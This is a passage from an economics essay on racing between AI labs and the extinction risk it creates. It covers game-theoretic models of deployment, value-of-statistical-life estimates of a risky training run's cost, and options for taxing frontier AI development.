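Tan imagines two players, either of which could deploy AGI now. The one that deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. The AGI is worth V if it works safely, which has probability π, and the leader pays a cost I to deploy it. (Tan's π is a probability of safety and has nothing to do with Gan's π.) If it is unsafe, each player suffers a loss D. The follower gets a share S of the prize. The payoffs are:

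leader = (1−S)πV − (1−π)D − I

follower = SπV − (1−π)D

The expected loss, (1−π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player choosing between the two roles compares their payoffs.

Suppose the AGI has a 90% chance of being safe, deployment costs 1, each player would lose 100 in a disaster, and the winner takes everything, so S is zero. The leader expects 0.9V − 11 and the follower expects −10. Leading is therefore better whenever V, the value of the AGI, is greater than about 1.1.

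By comparison, a player with no rival, who could avoid the risk altogether by doing nothing, would deploy only if 0.9V exceeded 11, so the AGI would have to be worth at least 12.2. Tan's social planner counts the loss to both players and would wait until V reached 23.3. The table also shows what would happen if the disaster caused twice the loss.

| Who would deploy | Minimum V if D is 100 | Minimum V if D is 200 |
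|---|---|---|
| A player who expects the rival to deploy otherwise | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| A player with no rival | 12.2 | 23.3 |
| A planner who counts both players' losses | 23.3 | 45.6 |

Tan calls the range between the first two thresholds the "suicide region". If the AGI is worth 5, the leader expects to lose 6.5 by deploying it, and the follower expects to lose 10. Each player therefore rushes to deploy first and take the smaller loss, although both would be better off if nobody deployed. A more damaging disaster widens the region, because the first threshold stays at 1.1 while the others rise.

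Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that when there are enough firms, they may race for something they expect to be harmful. Wioletta Dziuda told UChicago Harris that a firm would do this "because other firms are racing." A firm that stays out would suffer from a catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win.

A developer that thinks it is safer than its rival has an even stronger reason to hurry. With S still at zero, the advantage of leading becomes

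π(self) × V − I + D × (π(self) − π(rival))

Tan calls the last part the "saviour premium". Suppose, with the same figures, that the player puts its own chance of success at 90% and its rival's at 89%. The premium is then 1, which covers the entire cost of deployment, so the player would go ahead even if the AGI were worth nothing. Here the size of the disaster does affect the decision, but in the wrong direction, because a worse disaster makes it seem more urgent to deploy before someone less careful does.

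Tan sees this reasoning in public statements by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman. It also fits Jacob Coxon's description of Anthropic's staff as believing that nobody else would act responsibly. One of two rivals may really be safer, and the world benefits if that one goes first. But each can believe it is the safer one, and then both speed up even though at most one is right.

Tan concludes that "warning shots", smaller AI disasters that might frighten developers into caution, would do little by themselves to slow the race. If such an accident only convinces developers that a catastrophe would be worse than they thought, it raises D, which cancels out. It might also convince them that AGI is less likely to be safe, but this has only a small effect. Even if the chance of success falls from 90% to 50%, a player who expects the rival to deploy still deploys once V reaches 2. A warning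 shot would slow the race if it led governments to change the payoffs, for example by requiring a leader to post collateral before deployment.

### Why the models disagree

The cancellation depends on Tan's assumption that if a player waits, the rival immediately deploys an AGI that is exactly as dangerous. A player who waits therefore loses the prize without reducing the risk. If the firm planning the example run knew that a rival would otherwise do an identical run the same day, it would face a 1-in-10,000 chance of extinction either way. The $100 million expected loss to its shareholders would therefore not affect its decision.

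Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where the payoffs from acting are the same but the payoffs from waiting are very different. A country that does not launch a first strike normally survives, so it compares the expected loss from attacking with a loss of zero. With the figures used above, its threshold is 12.2, and the threshold rises with the destructiveness of the war.

In Gan's model, each lab's work creates part of the total hazard. A lab that slows down reduces that hazard even if its rivals carry on, so it has some reason to care how bad the hazard is. It still slows down too little, because it counts only the benefit to itself.

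Real developers probably fall somewhere between the two. Suppose that when one player waits, the rival needs a few more months, and safety researchers use that time to raise the chance of success from 90% to 92%. With D at 100, the waiting player now expects to lose 8 instead of 10. Its threshold for going first rises from 1.1 to 3.3, or to 5.6 if D is 200, so the size of the disaster matters again. This is the saviour premium in reverse, because the player now expects the other's AGI to be safer than its own.

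So a developer that is far ahead has good reason to consider the danger, since pausing would cause a real delay. A developer with an equally capable rival, or one that wrongly believes it has such a rival, is closer to Tan's case. That mistake may be common when firms keep their best models secret.

Fudenberg and Koh show that a big enough danger can make even self-interested firms slow down. In their model, safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Risk arises only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. That firm can therefore prevent the danger by "pacing", which means advancing at the same speed as safety research.

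A firm's profits grow with its own capability, at a rate α, and shrink as its rival's capability grows, at a rate β. A firm that slows down therefore gives up growth of α, and it avoids losses of β only if its rival slows down too. Let g be the speed of safety research as a fraction of the maximum. The danger has to exceed (1−g)(α−β) before firms can agree, even tacitly, to pace together, and (1−g)α before a leader would slow down for a rival that never does.

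In Fudenberg and Koh's example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the two cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. The firms race when the hazard is below 0.5. Above 1, perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium (a situation in which neither firm could gain by changing its own plan). Between the cut-offs, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would prefer to pace, but a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced too.

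Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), as summarised by Tan, reach a similar conclusion with a simpler game. They start with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing whatever the other does. When the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first, the game becomes a coordination game, in which each player is willing to hold back if the other does. Tan replies that their players have not started racing yet, whereas his already expect their rival to press ahead. That is a fair description of the difference, but it means his result assumes the expectation that an agreement would try to change.

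Firms can only act on better expectations if they can see what their rivals are doing. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a model and revealing it. A firm that secretly works at full speed during the delay gains a lead before anyone can respond. If safety research moves at half of full speed and the delay is six months, the lead equals three months of full-speed work. When the danger is moderate, firms hold themselves to the pace of safety research only if the delay is short enough. This is an argument for letting outside evaluators see a lab's unreleased models, which would shorten the delay.

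*Racing to Ruin* (2026) presents a separate model by the same two economists, in which stopping is permanent and ends the danger from further development. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, endless racing, which makes disaster certain, can become self-sustaining. The outcome also depends on trust, which Fudenberg and Koh define as a firm's belief that its rival is rational. Every equilibrium ends in disaster when trust is low, but two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever when it is high.

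### More labs or fewer?

Having fewer labs in the race might reduce the risk. In Gan's main model, the racing hurdle rises from 5.0% a month with two labs to 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% to 81%. Each new lab is another rival to take the prize from, and each lab bears a smaller share of the hazard it creates.

In Gan's alternative version, where each lab adds a fixed hazard, competition can make each lab slower once there are more than three labs. The total risk still rises with each added lab, up to the five Gan tried, because something can go wrong at more labs.

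Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues agree that splitting an industry among more firms makes it more dangerous, and their reason is that a fixed pool of money and talent shifts from safety to speed. They also find that giving firms more resources always brings AGI sooner, but that the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. When there are few enough firms that each expects to benefit from AGI, extra resources can make it safer, because firms spend some of them on safety. With more firms than that, extra resources make it more dangerous. A policy that simply makes computing scarce could therefore make AGI more dangerous in a concentrated industry.

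*Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the three, reaches the opposite conclusion about how the number of competitors affects risk. It also studies rivals competing for a prize, but finds that the danger appears with just two players and that adding more makes the race less reckless. The most reckless player alone determines how much risk the others will take. If this model is closer to the truth, merging two careful labs would not reduce the risk while a careless one remained.

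Critics of government intervention worry instead that limits on AI development could mainly protect the companies that already lead the market, a concern Fudenberg and Koh note. Customers would then pay higher prices, an effect these models omit because they do not include customers.

Having only one lab would end the race. With N equal to 1, Gan's hurdle is 0.25% a month, the same as under a common rule. But a monopolist planning the example run would still weigh its own $100 million expected loss against a possible gain of billions, and would pay nothing for the 820,000 expected deaths.

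## Putting a money value on the risk

Before a government or a court can make a developer pay for a risk, somebody has to work out how large the payment should be. For a chance of human extinction, the calculation is

external cost = added probability × (people exposed × value of a statistical life + value assigned to future people)

The value of a statistical life is the money value governments place on preventing one expected death. In the United States it is about $10 million. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) takes this figure from the federal environmental and transport agencies. Economists derive it from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Hardly anyone would accept $10 million in return for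 certain death. Whether governments should price lives at all is a separate moral question.

### The price of the example run

Leaving future people aside for now, the example run costs each American one ten-thousandth of $10 million, or $1,000. For 340 million Americans, that comes to $340 billion. The risk to each person is small, roughly an American's chance of dying on the roads in a year, but the run imposes it on everybody. The shareholders' expected loss is $100 million, so the cost to Americans is 3,400 times the loss the firm takes into account.

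The world total depends on how we value lives in poorer countries. At $10 million per life, the expected cost to 8.2 billion people is $8.2 trillion. But people with less money can spend less on safety, so a value based on what they would pay is lower. Average income worldwide is roughly a sixth of the American level. If the value of a statistical life falls in proportion, it averages about $1.7 million, and the run's expected cost to the world is about $1.4 trillion. Americans, who would be 4% of the dead, then account for a quarter of that cost.

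The value of a life may fall even faster than income. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) values a year of life for the average American at about six times her annual consumption, and this multiple is lower for poorer people. On one of his assumptions, the multiple would be about four for someone who consumes a sixth as much, which implies a value of about $1.2 million for her life.

Any of these totals is far larger than the firm's likely gain. Suppose, as before, that a successful run would add $10 billion to the firm's value. If the firm kept only 2.2% of the total benefit, which was Nordhaus's estimate for American innovators, the run would be worth about $450 billion to the world. That is less than a third of the lowest total, $1.4 trillion. But if the run's risk were 1 in a million, the cost to the world would be between $14 billion and $82 billion, and the run would easily be worth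 it.

### How much to spend on safety

In a 2025 paper, Jones asks how much society should spend on reducing the risk if it is going to develop AI anyway. He begins with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans responded by limiting their economic activity, which cost nearly 4% of GDP. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large, so Jones suggests that similar spending could be worthwhile. He admits that the comparison is loose, since the pandemic was short and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount.

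He then applies the value of a statistical life, which is $10 million for an American. To avoid a 1% risk of death, she should be willing to pay 1% of that, or $100,000. This is more than a year's GDP per person, which is about $85,000. Spread over twenty years, it comes to about 6% of her income a year. A hundred of the example runs would add up to a 1% risk.

Willingness to pay sets a ceiling on sensible spending, but how much to spend also depends on whether the money reduces the risk. In Jones's model, the best share of GDP to spend, s, satisfies

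s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × remaining risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life, in years of consumption, is $10 million divided by annual consumption per person, or about 180. If effectiveness is 0.01 and the risk is 1%, multiplying the three gives 1.8%, so society should spend a little under 1.8% of GDP.

In his full baseline case, society faces a 1% risk of catastrophe after ten years if it does nothing. Half of that risk cannot be removed at any level of spending, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the rest. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. If only a fifth of the risk is removable, the best level of spending drops to 5.9% of GDP a year.

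Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran 10 million simulations, drawing each uncertain input at random from a range. The starting risk varied from 0% to 2%, the share of it that spending could remove from 0% to 100%, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the time available from 5 to 20 years. He also varied how much of the removable risk would be eliminated by spending a year's GDP, from 0% to 99%. The optimal spending to reduce the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the simulations. It was zero in 33%, typically where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. When he let the starting risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP.

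These averages depend on the ranges Jones chose, and the evidence is thinnest on how effective safety research is. His simulations give good reason to think spending should be large if that research works moderately well, but they can't show whether it does.

The best amount to spend on reducing the risk can also be zero, even when the external cost is large. In Jones's model, it would be zero if the baseline risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, and it is also zero at the example run's risk of 1 in 10,000. That is because, on his baseline assumptions, spending even a whole year of American GDP, about $29 trillion, would remove only a quarter of the risk. But the firm could avoid all of the example run's risk by cancelling the run, and would give up only $10 billion. Avoiding that risk is worth $340 billion to Americans, so it is worth avoiding if the cheapest way to do so costs less than that.

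### Growth against survival

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, the published version of the 2023 working paper, considers whether to develop the technology in the first place. In the working paper's simple model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% chance of extinction. Society should keep using it until

value of a year of life ÷ annual consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk

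For the average American, the left side is now about 6 and the right side is 10. The left side rises as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. How fast it rises depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. When γ is 2 or more, the gains shrink so fast that wellbeing stays below a fixed ceiling, however rich the person becomes.

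| γ | Years of using the AI | Consumption at the end, compared with today | Total risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2%, the right side is only 5, and society should stop immediately for any value of γ. Jones made up both risk levels to illustrate the trade-off.

Longer lives change the answer, because extra years of life do not lose their value the way extra goods do. When Jones presented both papers in July 2025, he reported that people with a γ of 3 would accept a 25% chance of extinction if AI halved death rates. An individual cares about her total risk of death, because dying from cancer and dying from AI are equally bad for her. But the 25% figure applies to a choice between having the AI and never having it, and leaves out the option of waiting for a safer one.

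In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find that the acceptable risk depends even more sharply on γ. In the April 2026 version, a planner acting for humanity decides whether to accept a one-off risk of immediate extinction to raise annual growth from 1.75% to 30%. With a 3% discount rate, the highest acceptable risk is 45% if γ is 1, 0.28% if γ is 1.5, and about 0.001% if γ is 2. The example run's 0.01% risk would therefore be acceptable if γ is 1.5 but too high if γ is 2, even if that run alone delivered all the extra growth.

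Growiec and Prettner think a γ above 1 is realistic, based on studies of individuals, though they warn that attitudes to money may be a poor guide to attitudes to extinction. They add that a few political leaders and chief executives will probably make the decision, and that these people seem unusually willing to take risks. Such people could accept a gamble that most of those it endangers would consider terrible.

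### When the catastrophe would come

So far the example run's risk has been a single event, but some AI risk accumulates for as long as people use a model. The external cost of a month's use is the monthly risk multiplied by the number of people exposed and the value of a statistical life. If the 1-in-10,000 risk were spread evenly over a year of use, the monthly risk would be 1 in 120,000, which would cost each American about $83 a month. Shutting the model down after three months would avoid three-quarters of the annual cost.

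A later extinction also takes fewer years from people now alive. Jones assumes that the average American has 40 years left. In ten years she will have 30, so he reduces the $10 million to $7.5 million. He then discounts future benefits by about 1% a year, which lowers the value to about $6.8 million. On these assumptions, the example run would cost each living American about $680 if any extinction it caused came ten years later. Children born in the meantime would add to the total.

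The risk of extinction may also affect how much people care about the future. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, find that a higher risk makes people less patient. Anyone who might die before a benefit arrives has a reason to prefer a smaller benefit now. The risk of her own death matters less to a parent who cares about her children as much as herself, because they will enjoy the benefit if she can't, but extinction would kill them too. In a family line of constant size, with no other reason for impatience, each year counts for 1 − M times as much as the year before, where M is the yearly chance of extinction. If M is 1%, a benefit fifty years away loses about 40% of its value.

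Growiec and Prettner conclude that the greater the danger, the weaker the incentive to prevent it. Their one exception, for measures that people believe will lower the risk, is a large one. Suppose people discount the future by 2% a year for reasons other than this risk. The future is then worth 1 / (0.02 + M) years of present wellbeing, where M is the yearly risk. Cutting that risk by a tenth of a percentage point is worth 1.1 years if it starts at 1%, but only 0.07 years if it starts at 10%. Removing the risk entirely, however, is worth about 17 years in the first case and 42 in the second. So people who think the danger is high may see little point in small improvements but still have good reason to support a measure that would end it.

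Extinction would kill a person's family and everyone else too, which also suggests that $10 million is too low. That figure comes from risks such as car accidents and dangerous jobs, where the victim's family usually survives.

### People not yet born

Whether to count future people is partly a philosophical choice. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, discussed it in a May 2026 Australian Treasury lecture, *The economics of human extinction*. On the total view, extinction also destroys the value of all the good lives that would have followed. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist lose nothing.

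For those who do count future people, the discount rate largely determines how much they add. Suppose each American has 40 years left, and someone whose years count equally replaces each person who dies. If we keep the value of present lives at $10 million, the example run costs the following amounts:

| Treatment of future people | Cost per living American | Cost to the United States |
|---|---|---|
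| Not counted | $1,000 | $340 billion |
| Discounted at 5% a year | $1,170 | $400 billion |
| Discounted at 3% | $1,440 | $490 billion |
| Discounted at 1% | $3,050 | $1.0 trillion |
| Discounted at 0.2% | $13,000 | $4.4 trillion |

If the future is not discounted and the human species never ends, the cost has no limit. At the discount rates of 3% to 5% that economists often use, counting all future generations raises the price by less than half. Leigh thinks such rates make sense for income but not for lives. He points out that a rate of 5% a year would make Christopher Columbus's life worth more than the lives of all 8 billion people alive today.

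Policymakers may not need to decide how much weight to give future people before they act. Jones's average estimate of the best level of spending, 8.1% of GDP, gives them none. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley also argue, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify large spending to protect people alive today. Counting future people matters more when the risk is small or expensive to reduce. In Jones's baseline case, counting one future generation the size of the present population raises the best level of spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP.

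### When the arithmetic breaks down

The formula gives a finite price because it puts a finite value on each life. In a 2009 paper on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman showed that such a calculation could produce an infinite price, a result he called the dismal theorem. It applies when people near ruin value an extra dollar enormously and the probabilities have a "fat tail", meaning that probability falls only slowly as outcomes get worse. Weitzman argued that we should expect fat tails where we have little data, because we cannot rule out extreme cases.

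Suppose γ is 2, so that a dollar is worth four times as much to someone whose living standard is half as high. Suppose also that each further halving of living standards is half as likely as the one before. Each halving then adds twice as much as the last to the expected value of a dollar saved for the worst cases, because the dollar is worth four times as much and the probability is half as large. The total is infinite, so on these assumptions society should give up almost everything it has to guard against those cases.

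Critics, including Nordhaus, replied that the result depends on special assumptions. If each halving were only a tenth as likely as the one before, each step would add less than the last, and the total would be finite. The theorem also requires the value of a dollar to grow without limit as living standards approach zero, which would make ruin infinitely bad. People accept small risks of death every day for modest rewards, so they do not treat even their own deaths as infinitely bad.

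I think the critics are right about the example run, since the value of a statistical life limits the loss. Weitzman's argument is still a good reason to examine unlikely but terrible outcomes closely, because they can make up most of the cost. Leigh notes that Jones's results do not depend on the theorem.

When society faces several possible catastrophes, Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck argue in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), it cannot decide which ones to prevent by judging each separately. Paying to prevent one leaves society poorer, so each further sacrifice hurts more, and a project that is worthwhile by itself may not be worthwhile alongside others. For example, Growiec and Prettner calculate that a planner with a γ of 1 would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction from AI. With 30% growth, that would set living standards back by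 only about seven years, but the planner could not give up another 87.5% of the original consumption to prevent an engineered pandemic.

This hardly affects the example run, because $1,000 is just over 1% of the average American's yearly income. It matters much more for a hundred such runs, whose combined price exceeds a year's income.

### Whose probability?

The added probability is the most disputed number in the formula. It is often called p(doom), the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similar disaster. Growiec and Prettner reproduce a list of published estimates from PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful systems. Of the three researchers who shared computing's Turing Award for their work on neural networks, Yann LeCun puts the chance below 0.01%, Yoshua Bengio at 20% and Geoffrey Hinton at 50%. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, says 10%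 to 25%, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky says more than 95%.

Estimates from groups also differ, though less than those from these individuals. The list gives 0.38% for "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction. In March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave an average chance of 5% that humanity would be extinct or nearly so by 2100, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. Metaculus users have little incentive to predict extinction, because they couldn't be rewarded if it happened. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, between 41% and 51% of AI researchers gave a chance above 10%, depending on the wording of the question.

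Some of these estimates include disasters that leave people alive but permanently powerless, and they cover different periods. They also describe the total risk from AI, whereas the price of a run depends on what that run adds. To get from one to the other, we have to divide the total among many runs. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 1,000 runs share it equally:

| Total risk from AI | Added by one run | Cost per American | Cost to the United States |
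|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (LeCun's upper limit) | 1 in 10 million | $1 | $340 million |
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | 1 in 260,000 | $38 | $13 billion |
| 3% (Metaculus) | 1 in 33,000 | $300 | $102 billion |
| 10% (Amodei's lower figure) | 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $340 billion |

The price is proportional to the probability, so a hundredfold disagreement about the probability changes the price a hundredfold. LeCun's and Amodei's probability estimates differ by a factor of at least a thousand. No other disagreement about the formula affects the price nearly as much, unless someone barely discounts future lives. The highest value of a life in Jones's range is three times the lowest, and the choice between uniform and income-adjusted values changes the world total about sixfold.

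A government that cannot tell which estimate is right should average the estimates, weighting each by how plausible it seems. High estimates raise that average a lot. Suppose officials are 99% sure that the example run is harmless but think there is a 1% chance that its risk is 1 in 100. The average risk is then 1 in 10,000, and the price is still $340 billion.

This gives a lot of influence to anyone who names a frightening number. Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger gets money by threatening a harm so vast that even a tiny chance of it seems worth paying to avoid. Growiec (2024), in *Existential risk from transformative AI*, asks whether spending on existential risk falls into this trap. Spending on a 1 in 10,000 risk does not, since governments routinely spend money to reduce risks that small. But the 1% in the officials' calculation has to come from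 evidence about the system, such as tests of what it can do and whether its developer can control it, because officials who gave 1% to any alarming claim could justify almost any price.

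## Taxing frontier AI development

The example run costs Americans $340 billion in expectation, while the firm planning it expects to gain $10 billion. A tax equal to the expected cost would lead the firm to cancel the run or make it safer. Because the tax would shrink in proportion to the risk, the run would be worth doing only if the firm made it more than 34 times safer, bringing the added chance of extinction below 1 in 340,000.

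No government can levy this tax exactly, because nobody can measure the risk of extinction. Lawmakers would have to decide what measurable thing to tax (the base), how much to charge per unit (the rate), who pays, when, and how to spend the money. Faivre and Cen work through these choices for a range of harms from AI, most of them much easier to measure than extinction.

### Who pays, and when

The tax should fall on whoever decides how far and how fast to develop a model, normally the developer. A data centre operator could collect it by adding it to the developer's bill, as a shop does with sales tax. Faivre and Cen warn that a tax on all training would also reach the many companies that adapt existing models to their own purposes, and that some of them would then use the models unadapted. These companies create little of the extinction risk, so a tax aimed at that risk can leave them out.

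Developers will try to pass the tax on to customers. When the harm is factory smoke, this helps the tax work, because higher prices reduce sales and the factory then produces less. It helps less when the danger comes from training AI models, because a lab that hopes to win the whole market with its next model may keep training at the same pace even if it loses some customers this year to higher prices. Faivre and Cen recommend taxing the harmful activity directly when the harm is hard to reverse and arises in production.

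A factory can pay for its smoke after emitting it, but if the example run caused extinction, no firm would be left to pay the tax and no government to collect it. The government therefore has to tax the risk by charging every run, including the 9,999 in 10,000 that do no harm. It also has to announce the amount before the run starts, because a surprise bill afterwards cannot change the developer's decision to proceed. Collecting the tax in advance keeps the developer from spending the money on the run and being unable to pay.

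The danger from using a finished model builds up over time, so a monthly charge suits it better. If the charge on the example run were spread evenly over a year of use, it would be about $28 billion a month, counting only American lives. The firm could stop paying by switching the model off.

The tax discourages risk whatever the government does with the revenue. Jones ended his July 2025 talk by asking whether to tax GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, and spend the money on safety research. Faivre and Cen would also use an AI tax to fund oversight, as fees from tobacco companies already help fund tobacco regulation in the United States. Even a small tax could greatly increase the budget of the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which could receive at most $10 million from the 2026 appropriation they describe. But an agency funded by the tax would lose income whenever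 the tax stopped a dangerous training run, so it would be safer to give the agency a fixed budget.

### What to tax

A good tax base would rise and fall with the hazard, be easy to measure, and be hard to avoid. None of the candidates meets all three conditions.

| Base | Link to the hazard | Measurement | How a lab could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing used for training | Fair, since larger runs tend to produce more capable models | Fairly easy, especially in rented data centres | Use more efficient methods, or label training as something else |
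| Chips | Weak, since the same chip can train a model, test its safety or serve customers | Easy at the point of sale | Keep old chips longer, or rent chips abroad |
| Tokens sold | Weak for training, better for dangers that grow with public use | Fairly easy from billing records | Use models internally |
| Revenue or profit | Very weak | Easy | Move profits to a low-tax country |
| Share of computing spent on capability research | Strong for the speed of the race | Hard | Call capability research safety research |
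| Assessed risk | Strongest, if the assessment is right | Very hard | Withhold bad test results |

Faivre and Cen suggest addressing the dangers of large models by taxing unusually high profits, because such a tax falls on the firms that gain most. They accept that it does not price any particular harm. A 50% tax on the example run's profit would cut the firm's gain to $5 billion. Shareholders who cared only about money would then approve the run at any risk below 1 in 200, down from 1 in 100. A risk of 1 in 200 still means 41 million expected deaths. The tax would also take just as much from a perfectly safe run with the same profit.

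Tokens are the small pieces of text that AI models read and write, and many providers bill for them. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a percentage surcharge on tokens sold to final users. The data-centre operator would check the provider's count. If that check failed, the operator would apply an average rate for that type of model, and it would inspect the provider's system only as a last resort.

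A token tax might be practical, but it would miss most of what a frontier lab does. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), at least 73% of the computing spending in one frontier lab's 2026 accounts went to uses other than serving paying customers. The tax could even speed up the race between labs, because taxing customer use makes research relatively more attractive. Anthropic describes its computing as "a single, fungible pool", which it divides between research, customers and its own use, so a lab might respond to the tax by moving some of its chips to research.

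Training compute is a better tax base. Gan cites research which found that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. But training compute is still only loosely linked to danger, because better methods let a lab reach a given capability with less compute each year, which would lower the tax on the same advance.

A tax on assessed risk gives firms the best incentive to reduce that risk. Suppose a safer version of the example run carries a risk of 1 in a million, which costs Americans $3.4 billion. A precaution that halves this risk for $60 million would save the firm $1.7 billion in tax, so the firm would take it. A tax on computing would offer no such saving, and would raise the firm's tax bill if the precaution involved extra testing on taxed chips. However, the developer has most of the evidence about the risk, and would pay less tax if the estimate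 were low. Faivre and Cen discuss a compromise in which firms pay less tax on models that pass public safety tests, but warn that firms may learn to pass the tests without making their systems much safer.

### Taxes designed to raise money

Most proposals to tax AI address problems other than existential risk. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) lists proposals for taxes on capital income, wealth, robots, AI chips and tokens in a discussion of how to share the gains from AI. Irwin and his co-authors propose a token tax to protect public revenue and living standards if AI replaces workers.

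The fullest economic analysis is Korinek and Lockwood's *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026). It examines how governments could raise revenue if wages, which they now tax heavily, shrank as a share of income. (Korinek holds an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.) In the first stage the paper considers, people still do most of the consuming, so governments should mainly tax what people buy, including tokens for personal use. Korinek and Lockwood advise against taxing the computing that firms use in production, because this discourages investment and leaves less output to share. They would therefore exempt AI development from a compute tax.

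A token tax is sensible if the aim is revenue, but it would exempt the training activity that creates most of the danger. A revenue tax works best when it changes behaviour as little as possible, while a corrective tax works only by changing it. Irwin and colleagues compare a token tax with a tax on the number of calculations a computer performs. They treat the second tax's greater risk to innovation as a drawback, but someone who wants to slow frontier training might consider the same effect a benefit.

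In a possible second stage, AI systems own most capital and reinvest nearly everything they produce. Korinek and Lockwood then favour taxing the systems' capital directly, at a rate that depends on how patient people are. In the basic model, if people value a benefit next year at 96% of the same benefit today, the best rate is 4%, however dangerous the AI is.

### Would dearer computing make labs safer?

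A tax on computing raises its price for safety work as well as for capability research, so its effect on risk could go either way. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study this with a model in which competing labs buy computing and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance improves a lab's chance of winning, and a disaster hurts every lab. For each lab,

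performance = B × (performance computing)^β

safety = A × (safety computing)^α × performance^(−θ)

Here safety means the odds against a disaster, so a value of 9 means a 10% chance of one. A and B measure how productive each kind of work is, α and β measure how strongly each kind responds to extra computing, and θ measures how much harder a system is to keep safe as it becomes more capable.

When the labs are identical, a higher price for computing makes them safer only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold is 1, and a tax leads a lab with a 10% chance of disaster to halve its computing for both safety and performance. The chance of disaster falls to 8.5% if θ is 1.5, because the drop in performance lowers the risk by more than the loss of safety work raises it. If θ is 0.5, the loss of safety work has the larger effect, and the chance rises to 11.7%.

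Nobody has a reliable estimate of θ for frontier AI. Jensen and colleagues cite evidence that helpful and harmless language models improve at similar rates as they grow, and they see this as a possible case where cheaper computing would increase safety. But the labs in their model decide only once, so the model leaves out the extra time safety researchers would have in a slower race. If that time is as useful as Gan assumes, more expensive computing could reduce the danger even when θ is low.

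A tax that exempted safety work would avoid much of the problem. If the lab halved only its performance computing and θ was 0.5, its chance of disaster would fall from 10% to 8.5%. In this formula, cutting performance computing alone makes a lab safer whenever θ is positive.

Jensen and colleagues also consider subsidising computing for one lab. A large enough subsidy can bring the chance of disaster close to zero, because rivals can no longer compete and the subsidised lab can concentrate on safety. This assumes that labs value performance only as a way to win. A moderate subsidy can increase that chance, because it improves the lab's performance without ending the race.

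Choosing which lab to subsidise is also difficult. When greater performance makes safety much harder, subsidising the more productive lab is usually better, although no subsidy may be better still. Subsidising a lab that thinks safety is hard reliably helps only if its rival thinks safety is far easier and only the winner can cause a disaster. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model for many combinations of parameter values and did not prove them in general. I would not base a large subsidy on them, but they are a good reason to doubt that helping the more careful lab must reduce risk.

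### Changing the rate as people learn

A tax on adopting a new technology could start high and fall as people learn that it is safe. Gan writes that in a 2024 model by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, adoption is gradual when society learns about a technology's risks over time.

Suppose a new use of AI would bring $10 billion of benefits in its first year but have a 10% chance of causing $150 billion of irreversible damage. If a year of research would show whether the danger is real, waiting would give up $10 billion but avoid an expected loss of $15 billion. A first-year tax of $15 billion would lead a firm to wait, even one that would keep all of the benefit.

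The conclusion changes if people can learn about the danger only by using the technology, because waiting then teaches them nothing. Gan contrasts Acemoglu and Lensman's result with that of another economist, Joshua Gans, who finds that this kind of learning generally favours faster adoption. A government might then charge little for small trials and much more for wide release. Trials can reveal ordinary faults, but nobody can learn by experience that a system causes extinction. A tax on frontier models that fell with each year without a disaster would reward luck, so any reduction would have to depend on research and testing.

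### A rate from the race between labs

Gan's model of three racing labs provides enough information to calculate one corrective tax rate, although the calculation below is not Gan's. The rate is the charge for each month of earlier arrival that would leave a lab with no reason to go slightly faster than the common rule that suits all three.

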